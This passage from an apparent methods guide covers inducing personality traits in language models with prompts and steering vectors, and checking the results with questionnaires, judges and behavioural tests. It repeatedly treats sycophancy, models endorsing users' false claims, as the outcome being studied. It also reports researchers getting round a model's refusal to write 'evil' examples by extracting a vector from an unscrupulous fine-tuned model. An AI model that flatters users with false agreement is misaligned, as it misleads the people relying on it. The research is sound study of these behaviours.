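Suppose an experiment measures sycophancy and induces agreeableness with the prompt "You are agreeable and go along with what people say." The second half of that sentence tells the model to be sycophantic. If the model then endorses more false claims, the experiment has shown that it follows instructions. A better prompt describes agreeableness in situations far from the outcome, such as letting friends choose the restaurant or lending a neighbour a ladder. The prompt for low agreeableness should describe the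 same situations at the same length.

Adding examples to a prompt strengthens it. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' emotion tests on Llama 3.1 8B, at high intensity, a bare instruction succeeded in 77.5% of open-ended answers, a descriptive paragraph in 84.2% and an instruction with examples in 87.3%. But examples also add content to the prompt, and these were short accounts of emotional experiences, which could influence what the model writes about as well as the emotion it expresses.

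A prompt can induce a trait too strongly to be useful. When the same team prompted for extraversion with examples, nearly all the answers on one test scored 5 out of 5. Real extraverts vary more than that, and an experimenter can't study how an outcome changes with extraversion if every answer is at the top of the scale. Words like "slightly" and "intensely" give only rough control over how strongly a trait is induced. Adding them to the emotion prompts changed how strong the tone seemed, but a subtler measure, based on the emotional associations of the model's word choices, stayed about the same.

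### Building a steering vector

Many recent studies follow the method in *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) to build their vectors. The method subtracts averages as described earlier, but the experimenter has to make several decisions before and after that step. For agreeableness, the procedure is as follows.

1. **Write contrasting prompts.** Some system prompts ask for an agreeable character and others for a disagreeable one. Bas and Novak wrote five of each for every behaviour and paired each prompt with 20 questions, which gives 200 combinations.
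2. **Generate answers and filter them.** A model told to be disagreeable will sometimes be polite anyway. An LLM judge scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards those that fail. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues kept only answers that scored at least 2 out of 3 for the role, passed a coherence threshold and didn't get stuck repeating phrases.
3. **Record the activations.** At each layer, the researcher averages the activations over all the tokens of an answer.
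4. **Subtract.** The average for the disagreeable answers, taken from the average for the agreeable ones, leaves one candidate vector per layer.
5. **Choose a layer.** The researcher adds each candidate while the model answers a separate set of questions and sees which has the most effect on the trait.
6. **Choose a coefficient.** On the same separate questions, the researcher raises the strength in steps and checks coherence at each one. The chosen setting is the one that expresses the trait best while coherence stays above a minimum fixed in advance.

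Both characters should answer the same questions in the first step. If the agreeable character is asked about friendship and the disagreeable one about lawsuits, the vector will encode the subject as well as the trait. For this reason, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues had every role answer the same 90 questions, including 75 from outside the role's own field.

The choice of what to subtract also matters. Those researchers subtracted the model's activations under its default prompt, so each role vector still contained whatever all role-playing has in common. Between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length lay along a direction shared by all six roles. When they separated the two parts for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the role-specific part raised their measure of success by 16.9 percentage points and the shared part raised it by 4.4. Subtracting a disagreeable character from an agreeable one should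 cancel much of the shared part, because both are characters. The shared part is also a reason not to compare a single persona with the unprompted Assistant.

Researchers agree less about where to record the activations. According to *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), they commonly use the prompt, the answer or both, and either take the last token's activation or average over all tokens. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) steered most reliably with activations averaged over the prompt, while vectors from the prompt's last token didn't steer reliably. For emotions, Banayeeanzade and colleagues had the most success averaging over all tokens of a linguistically varied dataset, and less with clean synthetic examples.

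The best layers are usually near the middle, but not always at the same relative depth, so a layer that worked in one model is only a starting guess for another. Banayeeanzade and colleagues chose layers 32 and 33 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B, 17 and 18 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B, and 25 and 26 of 36 in Qwen3 4B.

Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation between how far apart the two sets of examples are and how well the resulting vector steers (r = −0.045), so separation is of little use for judging a vector in advance. They recommend collecting more examples instead of looking for more extreme ones. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more data could be used at higher coefficients before the text became incoherent.

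### Setting the strength

Bas and Novak found that as the steering coefficient increases, expression of the trait rises to a peak at a low or moderate value and then declines, while coherence and relevance fall throughout. A steered model that barely shows the trait may therefore need a smaller coefficient.

Coefficients are hard to compare. Even after scaling every vector to a length of 1, Banayeeanzade and colleagues needed coefficients of 3 to 9 in Llama 3.1 70B, 20 to 40 in Qwen3 4B and 1,000 to 1,800 in Gemma 3 4B. A reported "steering strength of 5" therefore means very little unless the unit is also given. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues express strength as a fraction of the typical length of the activation vectors at the steered layer. If that length is 50, a strength of 0.3 adds a vector of length 15. Blas and colleagues define a strength of 1 as half the difference between the average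 high-trait and low-trait examples.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, rescale the coefficient by its effect on behaviour. They look for the range over which the measured trait rises steadily, then relabel its ends −1 and +1. For one vector, which made a model seek power, the useful range was about −0.6 to 0.5. An experimenter who used the conventional coefficient of 1 would have gone well past the peak. They also propose setting the activation's position along the vector directly instead of pushing it by a fixed amount:

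h′ = h + (t − u·h)u

Here u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, u·h is the activation's current position along it, and t is the position the researcher wants. An activation already at t doesn't move. This approach steered about as well as ordinary steering, but it brings the activations for every answer to the same final position instead of shifting them all by the same amount.

A coherence check needs a stopping rule. Blas and colleagues stopped when average fluency fell below 95% of its unsteered level, or when more than 5% of answers fell below 90% of that level. The second condition detects a vector that ruins a few answers but barely lowers the average. Answer quality can drop suddenly as steering strength increases. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), at least 88% of answers in every question category were valid at strengths up to 2, but fewer than 68% were valid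 at a strength of 4.

Testing several strengths in the main experiment is also worthwhile. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trials found a moderately relationship-seeking model more appealing than either the cold versions or the warmest one. An experiment with only the two extremes would have missed this peak. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models on the same behaviour and found that the median model released in 2025 matched a multiplier of 0.28. With this benchmark, readers can see that a model at +1 is a good deal warmer than a typical product.

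### When a good vector barely steers

Adding any large vector disturbs a model, so a change in behaviour doesn't show that the vector's direction mattered. The usual control is a *random direction*, a random vector of the same length added at the same layer. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model to write stories with more or fewer social events, and found that random vectors of the same strength also reduced the measure of social content. If the paper had compared steering only with the unsteered model, part of the apparent effect of steering toward fewer social events would have been this general disturbance.

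Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used the random-direction control and also examined the vectors thoroughly. They built vectors for six occupations in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the occupations were deliberately similar, such as a lawyer who handles mergers and a professor of corporate law.

They first tested whether each vector was *stable*, meaning that repeating the procedure gave nearly the same direction. They measured this with the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Across 30 repetitions per role, with some randomness in the model's answers, the average cosine between vectors for the same role was 0.90 to 0.98 in Qwen and 0.91 to 0.97 in Llama. The vectors were also *separable*. Each was closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other. Even the lawyer and the law professor were 37 degrees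 apart in Llama and about 50 in Qwen.

A role's vector built from questions in its own field also mostly matched the one built from questions outside that field. The main exception was the cashier role in Llama, where vectors built from outside questions sometimes resembled another role's. Both models had well-formed role vectors by these tests.

The researchers then added the vectors while the models answered questions. An answer counted as a success if the judge gave it full marks for the role and at least 75 out of 100 for coherence, and it didn't degenerate into repetition. In Qwen, steering raised the success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%, a gain of 22.8 points before rounding. The random direction changed it by 2.4 points, with a 95% interval that included zero.

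The random direction doesn't rule out the possibility that a role vector makes answers more confident or expert in a way that suits any occupation. To check this, the judge scored each answer on the rubrics for all six roles. In Qwen, success on the intended role's rubric rose by 24.7 points more than the average rise on the other five. When asked which of the six roles an answer reflected, the judge was right for 36.9% of steered answers and 17.0% of unsteered ones, where chance was 16.7%. The same model, GPT-4.1-mini, did all the judging. The only human check was by one author, who agreed with it on 78% of 50 difficult pairs of answers.

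In Llama, the largest gain was 7.0 points, and it appeared only when the model always chose its most probable next token. With random sampling, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. At the highest randomness tested, steering lowered coherence from 96.0 to 85.7 and raised the success rate by 0.2 points. In a wider search, none of 103 combinations of layer and strength raised Llama's average role score above the unsteered level, whereas 37 of 70 did in Qwen.

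So a stable, separable vector may describe well how the model's activations differ between roles, yet barely change its behaviour. The researchers also built a vector for speaking French. It made Qwen answer in clear French but failed in Llama at every strength, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to roles. They don't know the cause. Chen and colleagues did steer the same Llama model, but they built their vector from the difference between opposite characters and used a finer scoring scale, so the choice of contrast may be partly responsible.

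Even in Qwen, steering did no better than a prompt. In the role's own field, the prompt succeeded in 80.0% of answers and the vector in 55.6%; elsewhere they were about equal. Adding a weak vector to the prompt gained another 5 to 8 points wherever the text stayed coherent. But in 30-turn conversations with Qwen, this combination started above the prompt alone and then fell to the same level, so a vector that passes tests on single answers also needs testing in long conversations.

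### Traits with little room to change

An induction can also fail because the model already has the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. An LLM judge scored each trait from 0 to 100 in the unsteered model and again at the highest steering strength. They called a trait *natural* if it started at 70 or above and rose by no more than 10 points, and *steerable* if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10. They called it *intractable* if it started low and stayed there, or if the procedure produced no usable vector.

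In Qwen, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, only 18 were steerable. Both models were naturally empathetic, trustworthy and patient, while steering could raise traits such as exaggeration and sycophancy. These labels are approximate because gpt-oss-20b was also the judge and the study had no random-direction control. Some "steerable" traits may therefore have moved because steering disturbed the model generally.

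The Big Five have the same problem. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that ordinary chat models already score high on agreeableness, low on neuroticism and near the ceiling on openness. If the default model scores 4.7 out of 5 for agreeableness, an induction can raise it by at most 0.3, and a result based on such a small change is especially vulnerable to confounds.

Researchers can find this out with little testing. Zeng and colleagues predicted their labels from 20 to 40 unsteered answers per trait and whether the model refused to produce examples of the trait. They were right for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. If a trait is near its ceiling, researchers can try to lower it instead. This works with prompts, but it may be harder with vectors. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, steering away from altruism had weak and variable effects, and stronger steering in that direction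 made the model offer more money in two of the games. The opposite of a vector for altruism may not be a vector for selfishness, so researchers need to test both directions.

A trait at the bottom of the scale may be hard to induce for a different reason. Zeng and colleagues couldn't build a vector for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil examples. They extracted one from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous, and adding it to the original model raised that model's evil score to 62. The original model could therefore express the trait, even though its refusals had prevented them from building the vector.

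### Directions that depend on the persona

A vector's effect can also depend on which character the model is already playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had the Assistant choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction in its activations that predicted its choices. They then added a vector in that direction to one task and subtracted it from the other. In Gemma 3 27B, the chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task had the vector added. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

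Gilg and colleagues then used the direction on other personas in open-ended conversation. It made an evil persona more evil and appeared to make a contrarian one more contrarian. It also changed the Assistant's behaviour, but didn't make the Assistant measurably more evil. A researcher who had tested the direction only on the evil persona could reasonably have named it an evil vector, and it would have passed a manipulation check. Gilg and colleagues interpret the direction as representing what the current persona favours.

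A character description in the prompt can also cancel a vector's effect. Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B choose the five statements that best fitted it from a list of ten, half typical of extraverts and half of introverts. Steering moved the choices from one pole to the other, but when the prompt also described an extraverted character, the same vectors had no visible effect at any strength. Blas and colleagues, however, found that vectors add to the effect of a prompt in most models. One possible reason for the difference is that Frising and Balcells changed the activations only at the last token of the input, while Blas and colleagues changed them at every token of the answer. Blas and colleagues also found that steering more tokens had a stronger effect. In addition, Frising and Balcells tried to push an extraverted character toward introversion, whereas Blas and colleagues used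 prompts and vectors that pointed the same way.

A character prompt can make a model easier to steer. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting one number in the activations of Qwen3.5-4B changed the warmth of its replies more under a character prompt than on ordinary assistant tasks.

A researcher should therefore calibrate the vector with the system prompt and the kind of conversation the main experiment will use. Each persona needs its own calibration, because the same coefficient may make one much warmer and leave another unchanged.

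## Checking that the intended trait changed

After calibrating an induction, the researcher needs evidence that it changed the target trait. Checks range from asking the model to describe itself to recording how it behaves when the trait should matter. Behavioural checks take more work, but a model is less likely to pass them merely because its prompt names the trait.

### Four kinds of check

The simplest check is a personality questionnaire. The model rates statements such as "I value cooperation over competition" from 1 to 5, and the researcher averages the ratings for each trait after reversing the scores of any items that describe the opposite pole. This takes minutes and puts the model on the same scale as people. But the model can often infer the expected answers from its prompt, and it could give them without treating users any differently.

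A researcher can instead have the model answer ordinary questions and ask a judge, human or LLM, to rate how agreeable the answers are. This would expose a chatbot that rates itself as kind but writes curt replies, though it might miss one that keeps saying how kind it is. LLM judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong, so researchers should compare their ratings with human ratings. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), models played people with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Three LLM judges rated the models' accounts of a working day without seeing the persona instructions, and five psychologists rated 20 of the accounts. The average LLM and human ratings agreed closely (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement), though with so few texts the 95% interval ran from 0.57 to 0.99. The personas were also deliberately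 different, which made the texts easier to rank than those of two chatbots that differ slightly.

In a blind identification test, the judge reads a transcript without knowing which prompt produced it and has to name the condition. With two conditions, guessing would be right half the time, which gives the result a clear baseline that a rating of 4.2 out of 5 lacks. However, a judge can pass the test by using any consistent difference between the conditions. If the agreeable chatbot uses more exclamation marks, a judge could identify every transcript from the punctuation. Adding options makes the test stricter, because a judge who has to choose among the high and low poles of all five traits will probably label a merely lively chatbot extraverted, not agreeable.

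The most demanding check records choices in situations that never mention the trait. For example, the chatbot has to schedule a meeting with someone who asks, for the third time, to move it, and the researcher records whether it gives way, ignoring how warmly it writes. A single choice has many possible causes, so the researcher also has to test the blunt chatbot in the same situation and use several situations with little in common besides the trait. None of them should resemble the outcome the experiment measures. If that outcome is sycophancy, a check that counts how often the chatbot agrees with users measures the outcome twice. A failed check is also hard to interpret, because every version of the model may behave the same way in that situation.

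### When the prompt and the questionnaire share their meaning

A questionnaire is a circular check when the prompt already contains the answers. If the prompt describes the character as "cooperative, trusting and kind" and the questionnaire measures whether the character trusts people and likes to cooperate, a model can score 5 out of 5 by recognising that the two texts mean the same thing.

Questionnaires for people have a related problem. *Measuring the menu, not the food* (Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon, 2024) reviews studies that use text-analysis software to predict how people will answer questionnaires from the wording alone. In one illustration, the software gives "It is raining" and "The lawn is wet" a similarity of 0.80, but "The sun is shining" and "The lawn is wet" only 0.44. People rating these statements would probably show the same pattern, even if none of them had looked at a lawn.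 When researchers applied the method to a popular leadership questionnaire, it predicted roughly 80 to 90% of the pattern in people's responses. In another study, a respondent's first four or five answers were enough to predict the next 40 fairly precisely.

Arnulf and colleagues conclude that many of the relations psychologists find between questionnaire items are *semantic*, meaning that they follow from what the words mean. An *empirical* relation could have turned out otherwise. For example, people who call themselves cooperative also call themselves helpful largely because the words have similar meanings, but whether they earn less is an empirical question. On this view, much of what researchers have taken for Cronbach and Meehl's network of lawful relations consists of relations between the meanings of words.

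The software can't predict whether a particular person's answers will start near 1 or near 5. In a persona experiment, the prompt supplies this information, much as a respondent's first few answers would, and the model can infer the rest of the profile from the meaning of the items. Language models should be very good at this because they learn how words relate to one another from enormous amounts of text.

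Rewording the items doesn't solve the problem, because a paraphrase removes the shared words but leaves the shared meaning. In the leadership study, the software worked from English items and still predicted the answers of Norwegians who had read them in Norwegian.

A high score could reflect a real change in the trait, since an agreeable character should rate itself as agreeable, but a model that had only understood the description would score about as high. To estimate the score that comprehension alone would produce, researchers can show the description to the ordinary Assistant, without asking it to play the character, and ask how such a person would fill in the questionnaire. If its answers match the persona's, the persona's scores are evidence only of comprehension. Steering and fine-tuning are less exposed to this problem because the model has no description to read when it answers,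 although the examples used to build the vector or train the model may have contained the same words.

### The case for valid questionnaires

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) provides the most thorough evidence that personality questionnaires can work on models. The researchers tested 18 models, from Google's PaLM family to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each completed a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity.

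The researchers needed respondents who differed so that they could correlate one test with another. They combined 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing the items and five ways of presenting the answer options, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They presented each item separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options.

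They first tested *internal consistency*, or whether items about the same trait rise and fall together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total score is about equal to the sum of the item variances, and α is near 0. If the items move together, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and α approaches 1. For PaLM 62B without *instruction tuning* (training that teaches a model to follow requests), α ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 across the five traits. The instruction-tuned version averaged in the mid to high 0.90s.

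They then built a table like Campbell and Fiske's, with the two personality questionnaires as the methods. The first column below gives the average correlation between the two questionnaires for the same trait. The second shows how far this exceeds the correlations between different traits, a margin they required to be at least 0.40.

| Model | Same-trait correlation | Margin over different traits |
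|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (not instruction-tuned) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the two questionnaires agreed well, but its scores for different traits also correlated at about 0.56, so much of the agreement may have come from something all the traits shared.

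Serapio-García and colleagues also tried to change the traits. They described characters with 104 adjectives, including "cooperative" and "uncooperative", and used qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to create nine levels of each trait. In 11 of the 12 models they tested this way, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the questionnaire score was at least 0.80. Flan-PaLM 540B's typical score moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4 between the lowest and highest levels, while Mistral 7B Instruct's moved by only 0.78. Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness rose from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt described only agreeableness, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it described every trait.

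These results are open to the semantic objection because the prompt contains "cooperative" and one sample item is about valuing cooperation. The researchers recognised a version of this problem, since they had validated questionnaires against other questionnaires, and added a different kind of test. Four of the models wrote social media posts as 2,250 characters with different trait levels, and existing software estimated each character's personality from the posts. The questionnaire scores correlated with these estimates at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

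This is much better evidence than another questionnaire, because writing a post is a different task and the software didn't see the prompt. It shows that the personas affected what the models wrote. However, the comparison with people favours the models. The prompts ranged from extremely low to extremely high on each trait, and a wider range tends to produce a larger correlation. The model also had the same adjectives in its prompt for both tasks. In Flan-PaLM 540B, the extremely neurotic characters' posts often contained the words "stressed", "nervous" and "depressed". A model can write such words because its prompt calls the character anxious, without making more anxious decisions.

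The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), limits the claim of validity to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". Experimenters therefore can't cite it as proof that a questionnaire is valid for a new model or prompt, but they can use its method to test whether it is. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) point out that psychologists developed and validated these inventories for humans, so it remains unclear whether they apply to language models at all.

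### What an effect size of 15.44 means

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with a version of GPT-5. A prompt made it either extraverted or introverted, and either for or against a proposal such as higher taxes on the rich. To check the personality prompts, the researchers had each version complete the BFI-2, a newer edition of the Big Five Inventory, ten times. The extraverted version averaged 5.00 for extraversion (standard deviation 0), and the introverted version averaged 1.27 (standard deviation 0.34).

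They summarised this difference as d = 15.44. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

The value of s is √((0² + 0.34²)/2), or about 0.24, so d is 3.73/0.24, or about 15.5, which matches the published 15.44 apart from rounding. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large, so 15.44 looks like very strong evidence.

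The d is so large because s here measures how much one model's answers vary when it reads the same prompt again, whereas in a study of people s measures how much individuals differ from one another. If people's extraversion scores had an SD of 0.8, the same difference of 3.73 points would give a d of about 4.7, which is still enormous but less than a third of the published value.

Run-to-run variation also depends on the sampling settings. If less randomness halved the SD to 0.17, d would double to about 31, even though the average scores hadn't changed. With no randomness, d would be infinite. Even a tiny increase, from 3.00 to 3.10, would give a d of 15.44 if the SD were about 0.0065.

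The difference of 3.73 points is more informative than d, but the circularity problem is unusually direct here. Eder and colleagues put keywords from the BFI-2's extraversion items in the prompt and then used the BFI-2 as the check, so a model could reach the top of the scale largely by matching the items to its instructions. The average was exactly 5.00 with no variation, which means that the model gave the most extraverted answer to every extraversion item in all ten runs. All ten runs used the same prompt, so they don't show how another description of an extravert would score.

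Their second check is more convincing. They simulated conversations between the model and a user and had GPT-5 classify the personality in each transcript. GPT-5 was correct in 47 of 50 (95% interval roughly 84% to 98%), so the prompts clearly changed the conversations. The study found little or no benefit from matching the assistant's personality to the user's, and that result would have been uninformative if the prompts had changed only the questionnaire answers. But GPT-5 had to choose between introverted and extraverted, so its success doesn't show that extraversion was the only difference, or even the main one.

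A huge difference on a questionnaire doesn't always lead to a huge difference in use. The two versions' questionnaire scores differed by a d of 15, but participants rated the extraverted version only 0.39 points warmer than the introverted one on a five-point scale, and ratings for competence and trust didn't differ significantly. Warmth and extraversion are different things, so this isn't a direct test of the manipulation.

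### When the model refuses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Floor*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Lite personality prompts and checked the prompts with the BFI-10, a ten-item questionnaire. Claude completed the questionnaire under every prompt except the one for high neuroticism, where it replied that AI does not have human personality traits.

The refusal may be a side effect of the induction. The prompt told Claude to be cautious, worry about what could go wrong and hedge when uncertain. Zhang and colleagues think this strengthened Claude's existing tendency to disclaim human attributes. If so, the prompt changed Claude's behaviour, but the questionnaire couldn't measure how neurotic it had become. The researcher should record the score as missing and count the refusals, because scoring them as 1 or 3 would invent data. Asking judges to rate the model's ordinary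 answers would avoid the problem, because the model wouldn't have to describe its own personality.

Nova did fill in the questionnaire, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.0 to 1.0 under the same prompt. Yet it accepted more false claims, rising from six out of 20 (30%) to nine (45%). With so few questions, the increase could be chance. If it is real, this check gives no grounds for attributing it to higher neuroticism. The prompt's wording plausibly explains the low score, because being careful and considering edge cases sounds more conscientious than neurotic. A researcher who relied on the label "high neuroticism" without checking would not have known that the score had fallen.

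### How steady the scores are

A check also has to give similar results when nothing relevant has changed. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave questionnaires to a range of open models, reordering the questions 250 times. They made the models' sampling deterministic, so question order was the main thing that varied. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

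That figure is for single questions. If the errors were independent, the average over nine questions would have an SD of only about 0.1. But if an early answer shifts all the later ones in the same direction, averaging won't help nearly as much.

Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters less consistent and larger ones more consistent. Paraphrasing the questions made the larger models' answers vary more, though there were only four of these models. Reasoning before answering usually made the answers vary more. Rewriting the questions to suit a language model, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", did not make the answers more consistent.

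In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of equivalent changes to the prompt with the effect of the persona itself. They gave 13 small open models five personas and wrote five equivalent versions of four parts of the prompt: the persona's wording, the task instruction, the question and the symbols for the answer options, such as 1–5 or A–E. They measured how far the model's probabilities moved along the answer scale, so that moving all the probability from 3 to 4 would be a distance of 1. On the Big Five questionnaire, two equivalent prompts differed by 0.50 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model. Changing the task instruction or the answer symbols usually mattered more than rewording the persona or the question.

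They then calculated how much of the explained variation came from these irrelevant changes:

artifact share = A / (A + P)

A is the variation explained by the four irrelevant parts of the prompt, and P is the variation explained by the choice of persona. The share was above 50% for many questions. It fell as models grew, but was still above 50% for some questions in models with 14 billion parameters.

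Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. With seven larger models, the choice of persona explained 92.3% of the variation in self-reports, and the choice among three versions of the prompt explained 0.5%. The studies also used different kinds of personas. The ADHD personas described low, moderate and high levels of exactly what the questionnaire measured, which makes P large. Schwager and colleagues used general-purpose character descriptions that may have contained little about the Big Five. They also varied the questionnaire's instructions and answer symbols, whereas the three prompts in the ADHD study varied only the persona description. A strong induction can therefore stand out from the effects of changes in wording and format, but a subtle one may not. For example, if rewording the check moves a score by 0.3 points, rewording could account for a persona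 effect of 0.2 points but not one of 2 points.

A persona can also fade during a conversation while its questionnaire score barely changes. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had the ADHD personas chat for 18 turns with a neutral partner and measured them after turns 6, 12 and 18. On a scale from 0 to 36, the high-ADHD persona's self-reported score rose by 0.20 between the first and last measurements, but the judges' ratings fell by 3.50. The decline was largest in GPT-5.1 (5.5 points) and smallest in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.6). At each measurement, the judges rated the whole conversation up to that point, so the last few turns alone may have shown even less of the persona.

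Self-reports and judges' ratings disagreed even for models without a persona. In the single-turn experiment, these models gave themselves an average ADHD score of 14.7, while the judges gave their writing 2.19. A researcher relying on the questionnaire would have had a baseline that poorly reflected how the models wrote.

### From self-description to behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of how personas affect self-reports and behaviour. It first compares six models before and after instruction tuning and related training. The trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less on most traits. The relationships between their traits were also more like those in people. For example, higher conscientiousness went with better *self-regulation*, the ability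 to control impulses and pursue goals. By the usual standards for questionnaires, the trained models seemed to have personalities.

Han and colleagues then tested whether these self-descriptions predicted behaviour. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models tasks adapted from psychology:

- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones.
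- For social bias, it matched names associated with different groups to positive or negative words.
- For honesty, it answered factual questions and stated its confidence twice. The researchers compared its confidence with its accuracy, and the first statement with the second.
- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's conflicting opinion. Switching to the user's side counted as sycophancy.

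Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, with the expected direction in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen3 235B result was distinguishable from chance.

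These models all used ordinary assistant prompts, so their traits may have varied too little to predict much. The next experiment changed the traits deliberately. In people, agreeableness goes with more conformity and self-regulation with less risk-taking. The researchers tested agreeable personas on the sycophancy task and self-regulated personas on the card task. They built each persona in three ways taken from earlier research, including Serapio-García and colleagues' method.

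The analysis ran backwards. Instead of predicting scores from the persona, a logistic regression predicted from the scores whether the model had been given a persona or a default prompt:

log odds of persona = β₀ + β × standardised score + controls

A large β means that the score strongly predicts which persona gave the answers. For one method, β was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness, so each standard deviation increase in the score multiplied the odds that the answers came from an agreeable persona by about 52. For sycophancy, β was 0.03, so the same increase multiplied the odds by 1.03.

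| Persona | Measure | Range of β over the three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported conscientiousness | 4.2 to 4.8 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

All the self-reports in the table were significantly related to the persona. None of the risk-taking results were, and most of the sycophancy results were not, although at least one method showed a clear association. Han and colleagues conclude that the personas changed how the models described themselves but had little or inconsistent effect on what they did.

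Self-reported conscientiousness identified the persona better than self-reported self-regulation did, so a researcher who measured only self-regulation would have missed the strongest sign of what the prompt had changed. However, the regression included all six self-reported traits at once, so each coefficient shows what a trait adds when the others are held constant. The larger coefficient for conscientiousness therefore doesn't prove that it rose by more points. The behavioural regressions included only one score each, so their coefficients aren't strictly comparable with those for self-reports, but the contrast between self-reports and behaviour is too large for this difference to be a likely explanation.

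A more serious limitation is that each persona had only one behavioural test. If an agreeable persona doesn't switch sides on a moral dilemma, the prompt may have failed to make the model agreeable, or moral dilemmas may be a poor test of agreeableness in models. The main analysis also pooled 12 models, which could hide opposite effects in different models, like those Shah and colleagues found.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap with another test of sycophancy. An agreeable prompt raised Claude's self-reported agreeableness from 4.0 to 5.0 but left its acceptance of false claims at 15%. Nova's self-reported agreeableness also rose from 4.0 to 5.0, and its acceptance of false claims rose from 30% to 35%, a difference of one answer.

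Personas did change the choices of Ren and colleagues' simulated investors, but the prompt there stated the attitude to risk that the choice was meant to reveal, whereas "agreeable" has no explicit link to moral dilemmas. Richer descriptions may also help. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) built personas from interviews designed to bring out personality, and these personas did predict personality-related behaviour.

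A questionnaire score can't replace a measure of behaviour, and researchers have to measure the gap between the two for each induction. If an agreeable prompt changes only the questionnaire score, a researcher can still report its effect on sycophancy, but only as an effect of that prompt. To attribute the effect to agreeableness, the researcher needs some sign that the model behaves more agreeably in situations other than the one used to measure sycophancy.

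### Keeping the runs that fail

Some conversations will fail the check even when an induction works on average. Discarding them can bias the results, even though a chatbot that was never agreeable seems uninformative about agreeableness. The check comes after the manipulation, and the same things that affect the outcome can affect whether a conversation passes.

Suppose the agreeable and blunt prompts have no effect on sycophancy. Each chatbot responds to 100 false claims and endorses 20. A judge then reads every response and keeps only those that fit the persona. Endorsing a user's claim looks agreeable, so the judge tends to keep the agreeable chatbot's endorsements and discard the blunt chatbot's.

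| | Agreeable prompt | Blunt prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that endorse the claim | 20 | 20 |
| Endorsing answers that pass the check | 20 | 5 |
| Other answers that pass the check | 40 | 80 |
| Endorsement rate among passing answers | 20/60 = 33% | 5/85 = 6% |

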